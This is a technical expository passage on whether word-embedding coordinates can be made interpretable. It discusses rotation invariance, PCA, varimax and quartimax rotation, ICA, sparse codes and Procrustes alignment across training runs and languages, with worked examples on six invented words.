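Zobnin proposed a measure that uses the whole vocabulary. Scale every word vector to length 1, and let $W_{ik}$ be coordinate k of word i. The interpretability of the coordinate is

$$I_k=\sum_{i,j}W_{ik}\,W_{jk}\,(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j).$$

A pair of similar words raises the score if their values on the coordinate have the same sign, and lowers it if the signs are opposite.

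Write S for $W^{\top}W$. The double sum is then the kth diagonal entry of $W^{\top}WW^{\top}W=S^2$. Rotating the vectors turns S into $Q^{\top}SQ$ and S² into $Q^{\top}S^2Q$, because the Q and $Q^{\top}$ in the middle cancel. The total over all coordinates is the sum of the diagonal entries, called the trace, and we can move a factor from the front of a trace to the back:

$$\sum_k I_k^{\text{rotated}}=\operatorname{tr}(Q^{\top}S^2Q)=\operatorname{tr}(S^2QQ^{\top})=\operatorname{tr}(S^2)=\sum_k I_k.$$

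The total also equals $\sum_{i,j}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)^2$, the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs of words, so a rotation can't change it. On this measure, a rotation can make some coordinates more interpretable only by making others less so. Zobnin chooses the principal axes of the word vectors, which concentrate as much of the total as possible in the first few coordinates.

After scaling to length 1, the six invented words give these scores:

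| | Original | Rotated by 53° | Rotated by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis 1 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 8.8 |
| Axis 2 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| Total | 22.8 | 22.8 | 22.8 |

The axis that mixes royalty with fruit scores highest. This can happen in other embeddings too, because the score of an axis $\mathbf{q}$ is $\lVert S\mathbf{q}\rVert^2$, which is large in the directions where the word vectors extend furthest. The most extreme words in such a direction need not share a meaning that a person could name.

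A rotation can still make an embedding more readable overall. The identity holds because Zobnin's measure is quadratic in the coordinates. It doesn't apply to the distance ratio, which depends on which five words rank highest. One of Park and colleagues' rotations raised the skip-gram average of that ratio from 1.258 to 1.596 without changing any cosines.

### How categories spread over coordinates

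Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, instead started with meanings and looked for them in the coordinates. They compiled 110 categories, such as metals, animals and jobs, from word lists made for teaching. The categories contain 6,559 different words, with an average of 91 words each. They trained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors on English Wikipedia and kept the 50,000 most frequent words.

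For each of the 33,000 pairs of a coordinate and a category, they measured how much the distribution of the category's words differs from that of the rest of the vocabulary. A high average alone does not show that a coordinate separates a category from other words. Words for jobs average 0.38 on coordinate 221, but the whole vocabulary averages 0.37. On coordinate 57, job words average 0.44 and the vocabulary averages −0.05, so that coordinate does separate them. A category can also stand out without being at either end of a coordinate. Car words have almost the same average as other words on coordinate 133, but they vary less than half as much. Looking only at the words with the highest values would miss this.

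Most categories, including animals and tools, are spread over many coordinates, but a few coordinates carry most of the information about mathematics. Coordinate 2 mainly distinguishes the sciences, coordinate 45 responds to housing, rooms and sciences, and coordinate 6 responds weakly to many categories.

A statistical test found no significant departure from a bell curve in the values of 255 of the 300 coordinates. We would expect this if a typical coordinate mixes many unrelated features, because sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve.

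Şenel and colleagues also devised a score to replace human judges. For a category with n words, they take the 5n highest and the 5n lowest words on a coordinate and measure what share of the category appears at either end. Each coordinate gets the score of its best category, and the embedding's score is the average over its coordinates.

| Vectors | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 5.1 |
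| GloVe | 12.0 |
| New axes built from the 110 categories | 71.3 |

For a category of 91 words, a score of 12 means that about 11 of them are among the 455 most extreme words at one end of an axis. The score of 71.3 is partly circular, because the new axes came from the same categories used to compute it.

The random baseline is also weak because Şenel and colleagues drew fresh random vectors, which have no clusters. In GloVe, words from one category do cluster, so they tend to have similar values along any axis. The gap between 5.1 and 12.0 therefore shows that the embedding contains the categories, but not that GloVe's own axes are better than others. Testing that would require a comparison with randomly rotated GloVe vectors.

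They trained GloVe again from a different random start and report nearly identical results apart from the order of the dimensions. But they compared summaries, such as the number of peaks and the total strength of each category. Two different rotations of the same word vectors would also have similar summaries, so the similarity doesn't show that the second run had its own "sciences" coordinate.

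### Directions defined by words

We can build a direction from words whose meaning we know, instead of asking what an existing axis means. Madsen and colleagues describe how Bolukbasi and colleagues studied gender bias by projecting words onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Bolukbasi and colleagues also combined several pairs, including "daughter" and "son", and took the main direction their differences shared, so that the result depended less on one pair. In 2019 Kozlowski and colleagues built cultural axes similarly, for example from contrasts between words for rich and poor.

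The difference between two word vectors, $\mathbf{g}$, defines a direction, and rotating the embedding moves it to $Q^{\top}\mathbf{g}$. Rotations preserve dot products, so the projection of any word, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g}$, stays the same.

Among the invented words, "king" minus "queen" is (1, −1), and the dot product of "apple" with this difference is −4. After the 53-degree rotation, the difference is (−0.2, −1.4) and "apple" is at (4.6, 2.2), but the dot product is still −4. A researcher who reports this dot product would get the same number from another orientation of the same vectors.

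A general map A gives $\mathbf{w}^{\top}AA^{\top}\mathbf{g}$ instead, which can even have the opposite sign. For example, doubling the second coordinate of every word vector and halving that of every context vector leaves all the predictions unchanged. But the difference between "king" and "queen" becomes (1, −2), and the projection of "nail" goes from −1 to 5, so a word that leaned slightly towards "queen" now leans clearly towards "king". This is mostly a theoretical worry for word2vec's nearly balanced solutions, but the projections, like cosines, still depend on the equal split between words and contexts.

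Anyone who has kept the context vectors can avoid that dependence by projecting onto the difference between two of them:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{c}_{\text{he}}-\mathbf{c}_{\text{she}}).$$

This is a difference between two word-context dot products, so it doesn't depend on the choice of A. Its best value under Levy and Goldberg's formula is PMI(w, he) − PMI(w, she), since the two log k terms cancel. If a word occurs 60 times near "he" and 20 times near "she", and "he" is 1.5 times as common as "she" overall, the value is log 2, or about 0.69.

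However, one of the two projections compares a word's meaning with the meanings of "he" and "she", while the other compares how often the word occurs near each. "Wife" is closer in meaning to "she" than to "he", but in a corpus that often mentions men and their wives, it may well occur more often near "he".

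## Can meaningful axes be chosen after training?

The likelihood is the same for every orientation of the vectors, so choosing axes requires a second criterion, calculated from the coordinates, that changes when the vectors rotate. We then choose the rotation Q that gives WQ the best score. If a second training run produces the same vectors in another orientation, every rotation of the second set is also a rotation of the first, so both searches have the same candidates. If the criterion also has a single best solution, both searches find the same axes, regardless of the random seed.

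Most criteria for choosing axes don't fix their order or signs. They treat all coordinates alike and ignore their signs, so reordering or flipping the axes doesn't change the score. We might find a food axis again after retraining, but we can't expect it to still be coordinate 17. Choosing an order requires a separate criterion. In *Axis Tour*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2024) put axes with similar top words next to each other by treating the axes as cities in a travelling salesman problem. One stretch of their tour runs from Eastern Europe through Germany and France to Canada and Australia.

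### Principal axes

Principal component analysis (PCA) places the first axis along the direction in which the word vectors extend furthest, and each later axis along the direction in which they extend furthest at right angles to all earlier axes. With the singular value decomposition $W=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, the rotation is $V$ and the new coordinates are $WV=U\Sigma$. In a balanced solution, $U$ also appears in the decomposition of $WC^{\top}$, so these axes depend only on the fitted product.

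The axes are unique, apart from their signs, if the singular values are all different and none is zero. If two are equal, the cloud of words is as wide in one direction as in the other, like a round plate, and any two perpendicular axes across the plate are equally good. Values that are nearly equal cause almost as much trouble. Let a and b be the sums of squared coordinates along two principal axes, and suppose that retraining adds a small cross term e between them. The principal axes then turn by an angle θ with

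$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2e}{a-b}.$$

With e = 1 and a = 100, the axes turn by 6 degrees if b is 90, but by 38 degrees if b is 99.5.

Zobnin trained two 100-dimensional fastText skip-gram models on Russian Wikipedia with the same settings. For each component, Zobnin collected the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest, then paired the components of the two models by how many of these words they shared. The leading principal components overlapped far more than the raw coordinates did, and they came in almost the same order in both models. The later components, whose singular values are close together, did not match reliably.

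PCA finds whatever varies most in the text, so some of the stable axes have more to do with Wikipedia than with Russian. One axis groups function words and another groups names, but the fifth groups Wikipedia authors and words from the site's discussion pages.

Most principal axes are also no easier to read than raw coordinates. In Musil and Mareček's word intrusion test, GPT-3.5 found about 274 intruders on the principal axes, slightly fewer than the 292 on the raw coordinates. Musil and Mareček suspect that PCA concentrates the information in a few components and leaves the rest as noise. Zobnin's trace identity is consistent with this, since any gain for the first axes on that measure is a loss for the others.

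### Factor rotation

Psychologists wanted axes on which each test has a few large loadings and many small ones, and in 1970 Crawford and Ferguson wrote a whole family of such criteria as one formula. For an embedding with n words and d coordinates, we look for the rotation that minimises

$$(1-\kappa)\sum_{i}\sum_{k\neq k'}W_{ik}^2W_{ik'}^2+\kappa\sum_{k}\sum_{i\neq i'}W_{ik}^2W_{i'k}^2 .$$

The first term is large when a word has large values on several coordinates, and the second is large when many words have large values on the same coordinate. The number κ sets their relative weight. Quartimax uses κ = 0, varimax uses 1/n, and parsimax uses (d − 1)/(n + d − 2).

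We can try quartimax on the six invented words. The first term is 332 for the original vectors and 956 after the 53-degree rotation, which is almost the worst possible orientation. The minimum, 277, comes from turning the original vectors 8 degrees clockwise, which brings "king" almost onto the first axis. Turning them a further 90 degrees gives the same score, because it only swaps the axes and flips one of them.

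Because a rotation doesn't change a word's length, the fourth power of that length is also constant:

$$\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert^4=\sum_k W_{ik}^4+\sum_{k\neq k'}W_{ik}^2W_{ik'}^2 .$$

Minimising the first term of the criterion therefore means maximising the sum of the fourth powers of all the coordinates. If the words were spread evenly in all directions, this sum would be the same for every rotation, and quartimax could not single out any axes. Quartimax works only if the words bunch along some directions. Even then, the criterion can have several local minima, so searches from different starting points may end at different axes.

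Park and colleagues trained skip-gram and GloVe vectors for 306,491 words on English Wikipedia, then rotated them. They measured the result with the distance ratio, where higher is better.

| Axes | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Quartimax | 1.479 | 1.248 |
| Varimax | 1.477 | 1.289 |
| Parsimax | 1.596 | 1.261 |
| Second term only (κ = 1) | 1.300 | 1.102 |

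All these rotations keep the axes perpendicular, so the skip-gram scores that depend on cosines stayed at 0.374 on SimLex-999, 0.668 on semantic analogies and 0.652 on grammatical analogies.

The last row is low because, with so many words, the second term is almost entirely the squared total strength of each coordinate. This term is smallest when all coordinates are equally strong. A great many rotations make them equally strong, and most of these produce unreadable coordinates.

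After parsimax rotation, one skip-gram coordinate has the top words "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet", and another has "receptors", "receptor", "neurons", "apoptosis" and "neuronal". One end of an axis is usually easier to read than the other. When Park and colleagues scored only the end with the larger values, the parsimax ratio rose to 2.442.

They also tried oblique rotations, which allow axes that are not perpendicular. These rotations are invertible but change cosines. Oblique varimax raised the SimLex-999 score to 0.422 but lowered accuracy on grammatical analogies to 0.624. Its distance ratio was 1.398, lower than with perpendicular axes.

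Park and colleagues did not test the rotated coordinates with human judges, so their evidence that the coordinates are readable comes from the distance ratio and lists of top words.

### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) was invented to separate mixed signals, such as the voices of several people speaking at once. It assumes that each observed coordinate is a weighted sum of hidden components that vary independently, and it tries to recover those components.

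A sum of independent quantities tends to look more like a bell curve, or Gaussian, than the quantities themselves. ICA therefore looks for the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. One measure of this is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and positive when extreme values are more common. Take two independent components with variance 1 and excess kurtosis $h_1$ and $h_2$. Along a direction at angle θ to the first, the excess kurtosis is

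$$h_1\cos^4\theta+h_2\sin^4\theta .$$

If two independent components with equal variance each have an excess kurtosis of 6, the excess kurtosis of the data is 6 along either true axis and 3 halfway between them, so the true axes stand out. If both components are Gaussian, it is zero at every angle and can't be used to find the axes.

A better measure would not help in the Gaussian case. A spherical Gaussian cloud has a density proportional to $\exp(-\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2/2)$, which depends only on the distance from the centre, so rotating the cloud leaves its distribution unchanged. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) state in *DSReg* that no criterion that uses only the distribution can detect such a rotation. Their method adds outside information. It chooses the rotation in which the hidden variables affect as few of the observed quantities as possible, and they prove that this recovers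 the variables if no two of them affect exactly the same set and their effects don't cancel.

ICA can tolerate one Gaussian component, because that component's axis must be perpendicular to all the others. In practice, word vectors easily meet the requirement of having no more than one. Most of GloVe's raw coordinates look like bell curves, but mixing non-Gaussian components would be enough to produce that shape. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, found that the axes from ICA were far less Gaussian than raw coordinates or principal axes.

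Before rotating the vectors, ICA centres and whitens them. Whitening rescales the space so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. (Apart from the centring, this is the map that Artetxe and colleagues get at α = −0.5.) Whitening changes the cosines, but for any invertible map A, the whitened versions of W and WA differ only by a rotation. ICA therefore finds the same axes in every solution that shares a product $WC^{\top}$, while PCA and varimax find the same axes only in solutions that differ by a rotation.

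Yamagiwa and colleagues trained 300-dimensional SGNS vectors on a corpus of 17 million words, whitened them and compared four sets of axes by distance ratio. ZCA, the first in the table, is the whitening that changes the original coordinates least.

| Axes of the whitened vectors | Distance ratio |
|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.04 |
| PCA | 1.13 |
| Varimax | 1.26 |
| ICA | 1.57 |

These scores aren't comparable with those of Park and colleagues, who used more text and didn't whiten. Varimax alone scores 1.26 in one study and 1.477 in the other. Within this study, ICA is clearly ahead. Its score rises with the number of iterations, from 1.42 after 100 to 1.52 after 1,000 and 1.55 after 10,000. Yamagiwa and colleagues call these differences very small, but stopping early gives somewhat different axes.

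People can read these axes better too. Musil and Mareček's annotators found 42 per cent of the intruders after ICA, compared with 31 per cent on the raw coordinates. The test covered both ends of every axis, but usually only one end of an independent component has a meaning, which lowers the score. If annotators always find the intruder at a readable end and guess otherwise, 42 per cent implies that a little over half of the 512 axes have one readable end, compared with about a quarter for the raw coordinates.

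The other axes may be mostly noise. ICA returns as many components as the user requests, whether or not the data contain that many. About three out of ten components were the strongest for only a few words, and those words were scattered over both sides. Musil and Mareček think these components hold noise.

Multiplying two of the readable components can pick out words related to both. In vectors trained on fiction, one component is high for words about sound and another for words about animals. The words with the highest product of the two include "growl", "barking", "purr" and "whine".

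Musil and Mareček also ran ICA twice on the same vectors, because the algorithm starts at random. A large share of the components in one run correlated strongly with exactly one component in the other. This tests the algorithm but not the embedding, because they didn't retrain the vectors.

### The same axes in seven languages

Beyond retraining, Yamagiwa and colleagues compared ICA axes across languages. They took fastText vectors that other researchers had trained separately for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, and applied ICA to each language on its own. They then used translation pairs (nearly 12,000 for English and Spanish) to match each English axis with the most strongly correlated axis in each other language.

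Many axes had clear counterparts. The five that matched best across all the languages represented first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants, and meals. Picking the best of 300 candidates will always produce some correlation, but when Yamagiwa and colleagues matched the principal axes in the same way, the matches were much weaker. They report similar matches between fastText and BERT, an early transformer language model, and between several image classifiers.

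Translation is a harder test because it uses all 300 axes at once. Yamagiwa and colleagues translated each English word as the nearest foreign word and averaged the accuracy over five European languages. They ran the test on the original vectors and again after distorting each language's vectors with its own random matrix.

| Method | Original vectors | Randomly distorted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, learned from translation pairs | 84.72 | 55.28 |
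| Best rotation (Procrustes), learned from translation pairs | 84.95 | 18.72 |
| ICA | 19.48 | 18.60 |
| PCA | 0.92 | 0.64 |

An accuracy of 19 per cent is far above chance with 50,000 words to choose from, so some axes really are shared. But if all 300 axes corresponded closely, reordering and flipping them should work nearly as well as the best rotation, which reaches 85 per cent. Many evidently correspond only loosely or not at all. Whitening probably also lowers accuracy somewhat, because it makes weak, noisy directions as strong as the rest. The paper doesn't separate these two effects. Its statement that ICA performed comparably to the supervised methods is true only of Procrustes on the distorted vectors.

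The distorted vectors do confirm that ICA is indifferent to the choice of A.

On a second collection of fastText vectors, ICA reached 43 per cent and the supervised methods about 79. Yamagiwa and colleagues attribute ICA's better result to the vectors' earlier alignment across languages. This can't be right if the alignment was linear, as it usually is, because ICA cancels linear maps. Here too, random distortion barely changed ICA's accuracy (43.31 compared with 43.27 per cent). The text used to train the vectors is a more likely cause.

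### Components that stay dependent

ICA is guaranteed to recover hidden independent components only if they exist, and in word vectors they apparently don't. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the dependence that remains between the components $S_i$ and $S_j$ of SGNS vectors. They used the average of $S_i^2S_j^2$ over all words, which is 1 if the two components are independent.

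The average is 1.927 for a component about dishes and one about beer. It is 2.323 for one about DNA and one about acids, largely because words such as "ribose" and "deoxyribose" have extreme values on both. It is 0.990 for the dishes component and one led by "statesman", "astronomer" and "philosopher", so those two are close to independent. Oyama and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4o mini whether a component's top words were closer in meaning to those of its most dependent partner or to those of a weakly dependent one. It chose the most dependent partner 69 per cent of the time and the weakly dependent one 27 per cent.

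The dependence that remains between ICA components reflects relationships in meaning. Food and drink are related topics, and no rotation makes them unrelated. This weakens the claim that ICA uncovers a unique set of components of word meaning. If independent components existed, different measures of non-Gaussianity should all lead to the same axes, given enough data, but otherwise the axes can depend on which measure the user picks.

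### Sparse codes

A 300-dimensional space has room for only 300 perpendicular axes, but a language surely has more than 300 topics. Sparse coding drops the limit. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, describe each word vector as a combination of K dictionary vectors $\mathbf{b}_k$, with K much larger than d, and try to make most of the coefficients $s_{ik}$ zero. They minimise

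$$\sum_i\Big(\big\lVert\mathbf{w}_i-\sum_k s_{ik}\mathbf{b}_k\big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k|s_{ik}|\Big)+\tau\sum_k\lVert\mathbf{b}_k\rVert^2 .$$

The directions matter because the sum of absolute values changes under rotation. The vector (1, 0) has a sum of 1, but after a 45-degree rotation it becomes (0.71, 0.71), with a sum of 1.41. For 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors, Faruqui and colleagues used 3,000 dictionary vectors, and 92 per cent of the coefficients were zero, leaving about 240 nonzero coefficients per word.

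The objective isn't convex, so different starting points can lead to different dictionaries. There is a single best dictionary only if the words are combinations of a few ingredients, and the data include enough different mixtures to tell the ingredients apart. The codes only approximate the word vectors, so unlike a rotation, they don't give another solution with the same likelihood.

In the intrusion test of Faruqui and colleagues, annotators found 57 per cent of the intruders for the original vectors and 71 per cent for the sparse codes. The 57 per cent figure is much higher than other results for raw coordinates, probably because Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 coordinates with the highest variance in each of four embeddings.

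Subramanian and colleagues drew their coordinates at random. Their method, SPINE, trains a small neural network to rebuild each word vector from 1,000 hidden values between 0 and 1. It penalises hidden units that are active too often, and a second penalty, z(1 − z), pushes each value z towards 0 or 1. They compared SPINE with Faruqui-style codes of the same size. The table shows the percentage of intruders that people found.

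| Vectors | Original | Faruqui-style codes | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 26.08 | 41.75 | 74.83 |
| GloVe | 22.97 | 28.18 | 68.35 |

SPINE has the best human scores of any method here, but the comparison favored it somewhat. Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings using an automatic measure of how coherent each unit's top words were, which is close to what the intrusion test measures. For the rival codes, they kept the settings that Faruqui and colleagues recommended, except that they reduced the size to 1,000.

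Making the vectors more readable also lowered their correlation with human similarity ratings, from 68.42 to 62.79 for word2vec and from 66.82 to 64.77 for GloVe. With 2,000 or more hidden units, the topics became even clearer, but the vectors did much worse in other tasks. Subramanian and colleagues point out that with one unit per word, every unit would be perfectly readable but the vectors would be nearly useless.

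The sparse codes also cast doubt on the distance ratio. Park and colleagues reported a ratio of 1.089 for Faruqui-style codes of skip-gram vectors, well below the 1.258 for the raw coordinates, although human judges in both other studies preferred the codes. Distances between vectors with 3,000 mostly zero coordinates may simply behave differently from distances between vectors with 300 mostly nonzero ones. Either way, the ratio is a poor way to compare methods that change the space, and parsimax's 1.596 would be more convincing if a human test supported it.

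### Axes from labelled words

If we already know which meanings we want, we can assign them to axes directly. Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, start from a list of words labelled, for example, as positive or negative. They search for a rotation that moves words with different labels apart on one chosen coordinate and words with the same label together. Each training step produces a matrix that is not quite a rotation, so they replace it with the nearest rotation before the next step.

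For English, they put sentiment on coordinate 1, concreteness on coordinate 11 and word frequency on coordinate 21, positions they describe as arbitrary. On words held back from training, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between coordinate and label was 0.622 for sentiment and 0.623 for concreteness. For frequency it was only 0.361, even though some of the test words had been used in training. They suggest that frequency is hard to recover because rare words can occur in the same contexts as common ones. On vectors trained on Twitter, the most positive words included "#blessed" and "#happy", although the labelled list contained no hashtags.

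Labeling three axes leaves nearly all of the rotational freedom. With d = 300, the rotations have 44,850 dimensions, and fixing three axes removes 894 of them. The other 297 coordinates can still rotate among themselves without affecting those three.

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, replace all the axes. They take 1,468 pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and compute the difference $\mathbf{g}_k$ between the two word vectors in each pair. The new coordinates of a word are the numbers $e_k$ that solve

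$$\mathbf{w}=\sum_k e_k\,\mathbf{g}_k .$$

When there are more pairs than dimensions, the equation has infinitely many solutions, and the method uses the one with the smallest sum of squares. An invertible map A changes both sides of the equation in the same way, so the solutions stay the same. POLAR coordinates would therefore be the same for any such A, but Mathew and colleagues first scale each word vector to length 1, and only rotations leave that step unaffected.

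Each of these coordinates depends on the whole list of pairs, unlike a projection. Suppose $\mathbf{g}_1$ is (1, 0) and the word is (0, 1). With only this pair, the word's best coordinate is 0. Add a second pair with $\mathbf{g}_2$ = (1, 1), and the coordinates become −1 on the first pair and 1 on the second. Adding "rich" and "poor" to the list can therefore move a word towards "cold". The problem is worst when the number of pairs is close to the number of dimensions. There is then hardly any choice of solution, and if some of the differences nearly line up, very large coordinates have to cancel each other. Mathew and colleagues call the results near 300 pairs unreliable and leave them out of their charts.

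Three annotators tested POLAR's axes on 100 words. For each word, they saw ten pairs of opposites: the word's five strongest POLAR axes and five chosen at random from the weaker half. The pair they chose most often was among POLAR's five for 87.6 per cent of the words, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. All five of their choices matched POLAR's for only 8.6 per cent of the words (0.5 per cent by chance), but the annotators didn't agree much among themselves beyond the first two or three choices.

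### A fact about language or about the criterion?

If an axis reappears after retraining, we know that the text, the model and the criterion together determine it, which we can't say of a raw coordinate. But different criteria can produce different stable axes from the same vectors. A stable axis may also reflect the corpus rather than the language, as with the discussion pages of Russian Wikipedia. Musil and Mareček found a component for the surnames of famous people called David, which surely owes more to their news corpus than to English.

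Comparing vectors trained on different texts gives better evidence. Axes for meals, ships and first names appeared in seven languages, in vectors trained on separate corpora. No criterion for choosing axes could have produced that agreement if the sets of vectors had nothing in common. They seem to have a similar shape. Food words extend far in one direction, where most other words are close to zero, and rotating the vectors moves this spike without removing it. ICA is designed to find such spikes, while PCA uses only overall spread and mostly misses them.

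So the spike is a property of the vectors, and probably of how people write about food, but we choose to make it a coordinate. We also choose how finely to divide it, because the criterion and the number of axes we ask for determine whether we get one axis for food or separate ones for dishes and beer.

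## Can vectors from separate training runs be compared?

Raw vectors from separate training runs can't be compared directly, because each run has its own random orientation. For example, a researcher might train one embedding on old books and another on recent ones to find out whether "awful" has changed its meaning since 1850. The distance between the two vectors for "awful" won't show this, since every word's vectors will differ between the runs, whether or not its meaning has changed.

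Suppose the six invented words in their original positions are one run, and the same words after the 90-degree turn are another. "King" is at (5, 1) in the first run and at (1, −5) in the second. These points are 7.2 apart, while "king" and "apple" are only 5.7 apart within either run. Yet the cosine between any two words is the same in both runs. In 300 dimensions, the cosine between a vector and a randomly rotated copy of itself is typically within about 0.06 of zero, as it is for two unrelated vectors. Comparing vectors directly across such runs would therefore make every word seem to have lost its old meaning.

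Averaging the runs doesn't help. In two dimensions, if the second run is the first rotated by 180 degrees, every word's average vector is zero. If it is a mirror image, all the averages fall on a line. In 300 dimensions, a rotation turns 150 separate planes, each by its own angle θ, and averaging the two runs multiplies the lengths of the vectors in each plane by cos(θ/2). For a random rotation, the angles range from almost 0 to almost 180 degrees, so vectors keep nearly their full length in some planes and shrink almost to zero in others. If we average the context vectors too, the dot products also shrink unevenly, and the averaged model no longer makes the same predictions as either run.

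Averaging a word's vectors across runs makes sense once the runs share an orientation. *Subdiffusive semantic evolution in Indo-European languages* (2022) trains skip-gram 80 times on the text from each period, aligns the 80 runs, and averages them. It then aligns the averages for different periods with each other.

### When two runs differ only by a rotation

Suppose two runs agree on all the dot products between words, so that $W_1W_1^{\top}=W_2W_2^{\top}$, and that each matrix has linearly independent columns. The columns of $W_1$ span the same space as those of $W_1W_1^{\top}$, and likewise for $W_2$. The two matrices therefore span the same space, and we can write $W_2=W_1B$ for some d by d matrix B. Substituting this gives

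$$W_1BB^{\top}W_1^{\top}=W_1W_1^{\top}.$$

Since the columns of $W_1$ are independent, we can cancel it on both sides, which leaves $BB^{\top}=I$. So B is a rotation.

Zobnin reaches the same conclusion by comparing the singular value decompositions of the two matrices, but also assumes that the singular values all differ, which the argument above doesn't require. Balanced solutions with the same product $WC^{\top}$ meet the condition for that argument. Real runs meet it only approximately, so we need the rotation that brings their vectors as close together as possible.

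### Procrustes alignment

Let X and Y contain the vectors of the same n words in two runs. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation Q that minimises $\lVert XQ-Y\rVert^2$. (Procrustes was a robber in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut them short to fit a bed, though a rotation does neither.) Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert XQ-Y\rVert^2=\lVert X\rVert^2+\lVert Y\rVert^2-2\operatorname{tr}(Q^{\top}X^{\top}Y).$$

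Only the last term depends on Q, so we want its trace to be as large as possible. Take the singular value decomposition $X^{\top}Y=U\Sigma V^{\top}$. Moving factors around inside the trace, we get

$$\operatorname{tr}(Q^{\top}U\Sigma V^{\top})=\operatorname{tr}(Z\Sigma)=\sum_i\sigma_iZ_{ii},\qquad Z=V^{\top}Q^{\top}U.$$

Z is a product of rotations and therefore a rotation itself, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when Z is the identity, which means

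$$Q=UV^{\top}.$$

The answer is unique if no singular value is zero. Finding it takes only one decomposition of a d by d matrix, however large the vocabulary.

To try this out, suppose the second run used more recent text, in which "apple" is often a computer company. Its vector has therefore moved towards the tools, "hammer" and "nail", while the other five words have only turned by 90 degrees. Multiplying the two tables of coordinates gives

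$$X^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}26&-63\\41&-8\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sigma_1\approx73.0,\quad\sigma_2\approx32.5,$$

$$U\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.92&-0.40\\0.40&0.92\end{pmatrix},\quad V\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.55&0.83\\-0.83&0.55\end{pmatrix},\quad UV^{\top}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.17&-0.99\\0.99&0.17\end{pmatrix}.$$

This Q is a clockwise turn of 80 degrees.

| Word | Run 1 | Run 1 after alignment | Run 2 | Remaining angle | True change |
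|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (5, 1) | (1.8, −4.8) | (1, −5) | 10° | 0° |
| queen | (4, 2) | (2.7, −3.6) | (2, −4) | 10° | 0° |
| apple | (1, 5) | (5.1, −0.1) | (3, 3) | 46° | 56° |
| pear | (0, 4) | (3.9, 0.7) | (4, 0) | 10° | 0° |
| hammer | (−4, −1) | (−1.7, 3.8) | (−1, 4) | 10° | 0° |
| nail | (−3, −2) | (−2.5, 2.6) | (−2, 3) | 10° | 0° |

"Apple" stands out, but the alignment has spread part of its change over the other words. Squared distance penalises one large gap heavily, so the fitted rotation is less than the correct 90 degrees. Fitting without "apple" gives exactly 90 degrees. With tens of thousands of words, a single changed word would hardly affect the alignment, but a change shared by many words still would.

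One remedy is to fit the rotation only to anchor words that we expect to be stable. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of semantic change in Sinhala, uses 210 anchor words to align its embeddings of different centuries. It fits the alignment with both the formula above and a trained linear layer that starts at the identity.

With only 210 anchors in a 300-dimensional space, $X^{\top}Y$ has a rank of at most 210, so the rotation would be undetermined in at least 90 dimensions. The anchors could also fit very well even if the two spaces had little in common, since a rotation can carry any 210 perpendicular unit vectors onto any other 210. It is safer to measure the fit on words that the alignment didn't use.

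*Dynamics of Meaning* also reports the size of the rotation, $\lVert Q-I\rVert$. For embeddings trained from independent random starts, this number mostly reflects the arbitrary orientations of the two runs. For a random rotation in 300 dimensions, it is about $\sqrt{600}$, or 24.5, even if both runs used the same text.

### Matching languages

Translation raised the question of whether a rotation is flexible enough. In 2013 Mikolov and two colleagues used a list of translation pairs to fit a general linear map from the word vectors of one language to those of another. The least-squares solution is

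$$B=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}Y.$$

To translate a new word, one multiplies its vector by B and looks for the nearest foreign word.

Xing and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that this method fits the map by straight-line distance but picks translations by cosine. Their translations became more accurate when they scaled all vectors to length 1 and required the map to be a rotation, which preserves length. For unit vectors, the squared distance is two minus twice the cosine, so a rotation that minimises the squared distance also maximises the cosine.

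Smith and colleagues gave another argument for rotations in 2017. If the score of an English word $\mathbf{x}$ and an Italian word $\mathbf{y}$ is $\mathbf{x}^{\top}B\mathbf{y}$, then $B^{\top}$ maps English vectors into the Italian space and $B$ maps Italian vectors into the English one. Mapping a word's vector into the other language's space and back returns the original vector for every word only if $BB^{\top}=I$.

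This is a reasonable requirement for a translation, but it doesn't prove that two languages have the same geometry. If one set of vectors is a stretched version of the other, no rotation can match them exactly, but least squares can recover the stretch. In Yamagiwa and colleagues' translation test, random distortion therefore harmed least squares much less than it harmed Procrustes.

We should therefore expect to need a general map when the runs may have split their products differently, for example when one comes from word2vec and the other from GloVe. We also need one when the runs have different numbers of dimensions. Otherwise the extra freedom does harm. With 300 dimensions, B has 90,000 adjustable numbers, so it can fit any 300 linearly independent anchors perfectly, including their noise. It can also stretch the vectors in a way that hides a real difference between two corpora. A compromise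 is to whiten both sets of vectors, as ICA does, and then look for a rotation.

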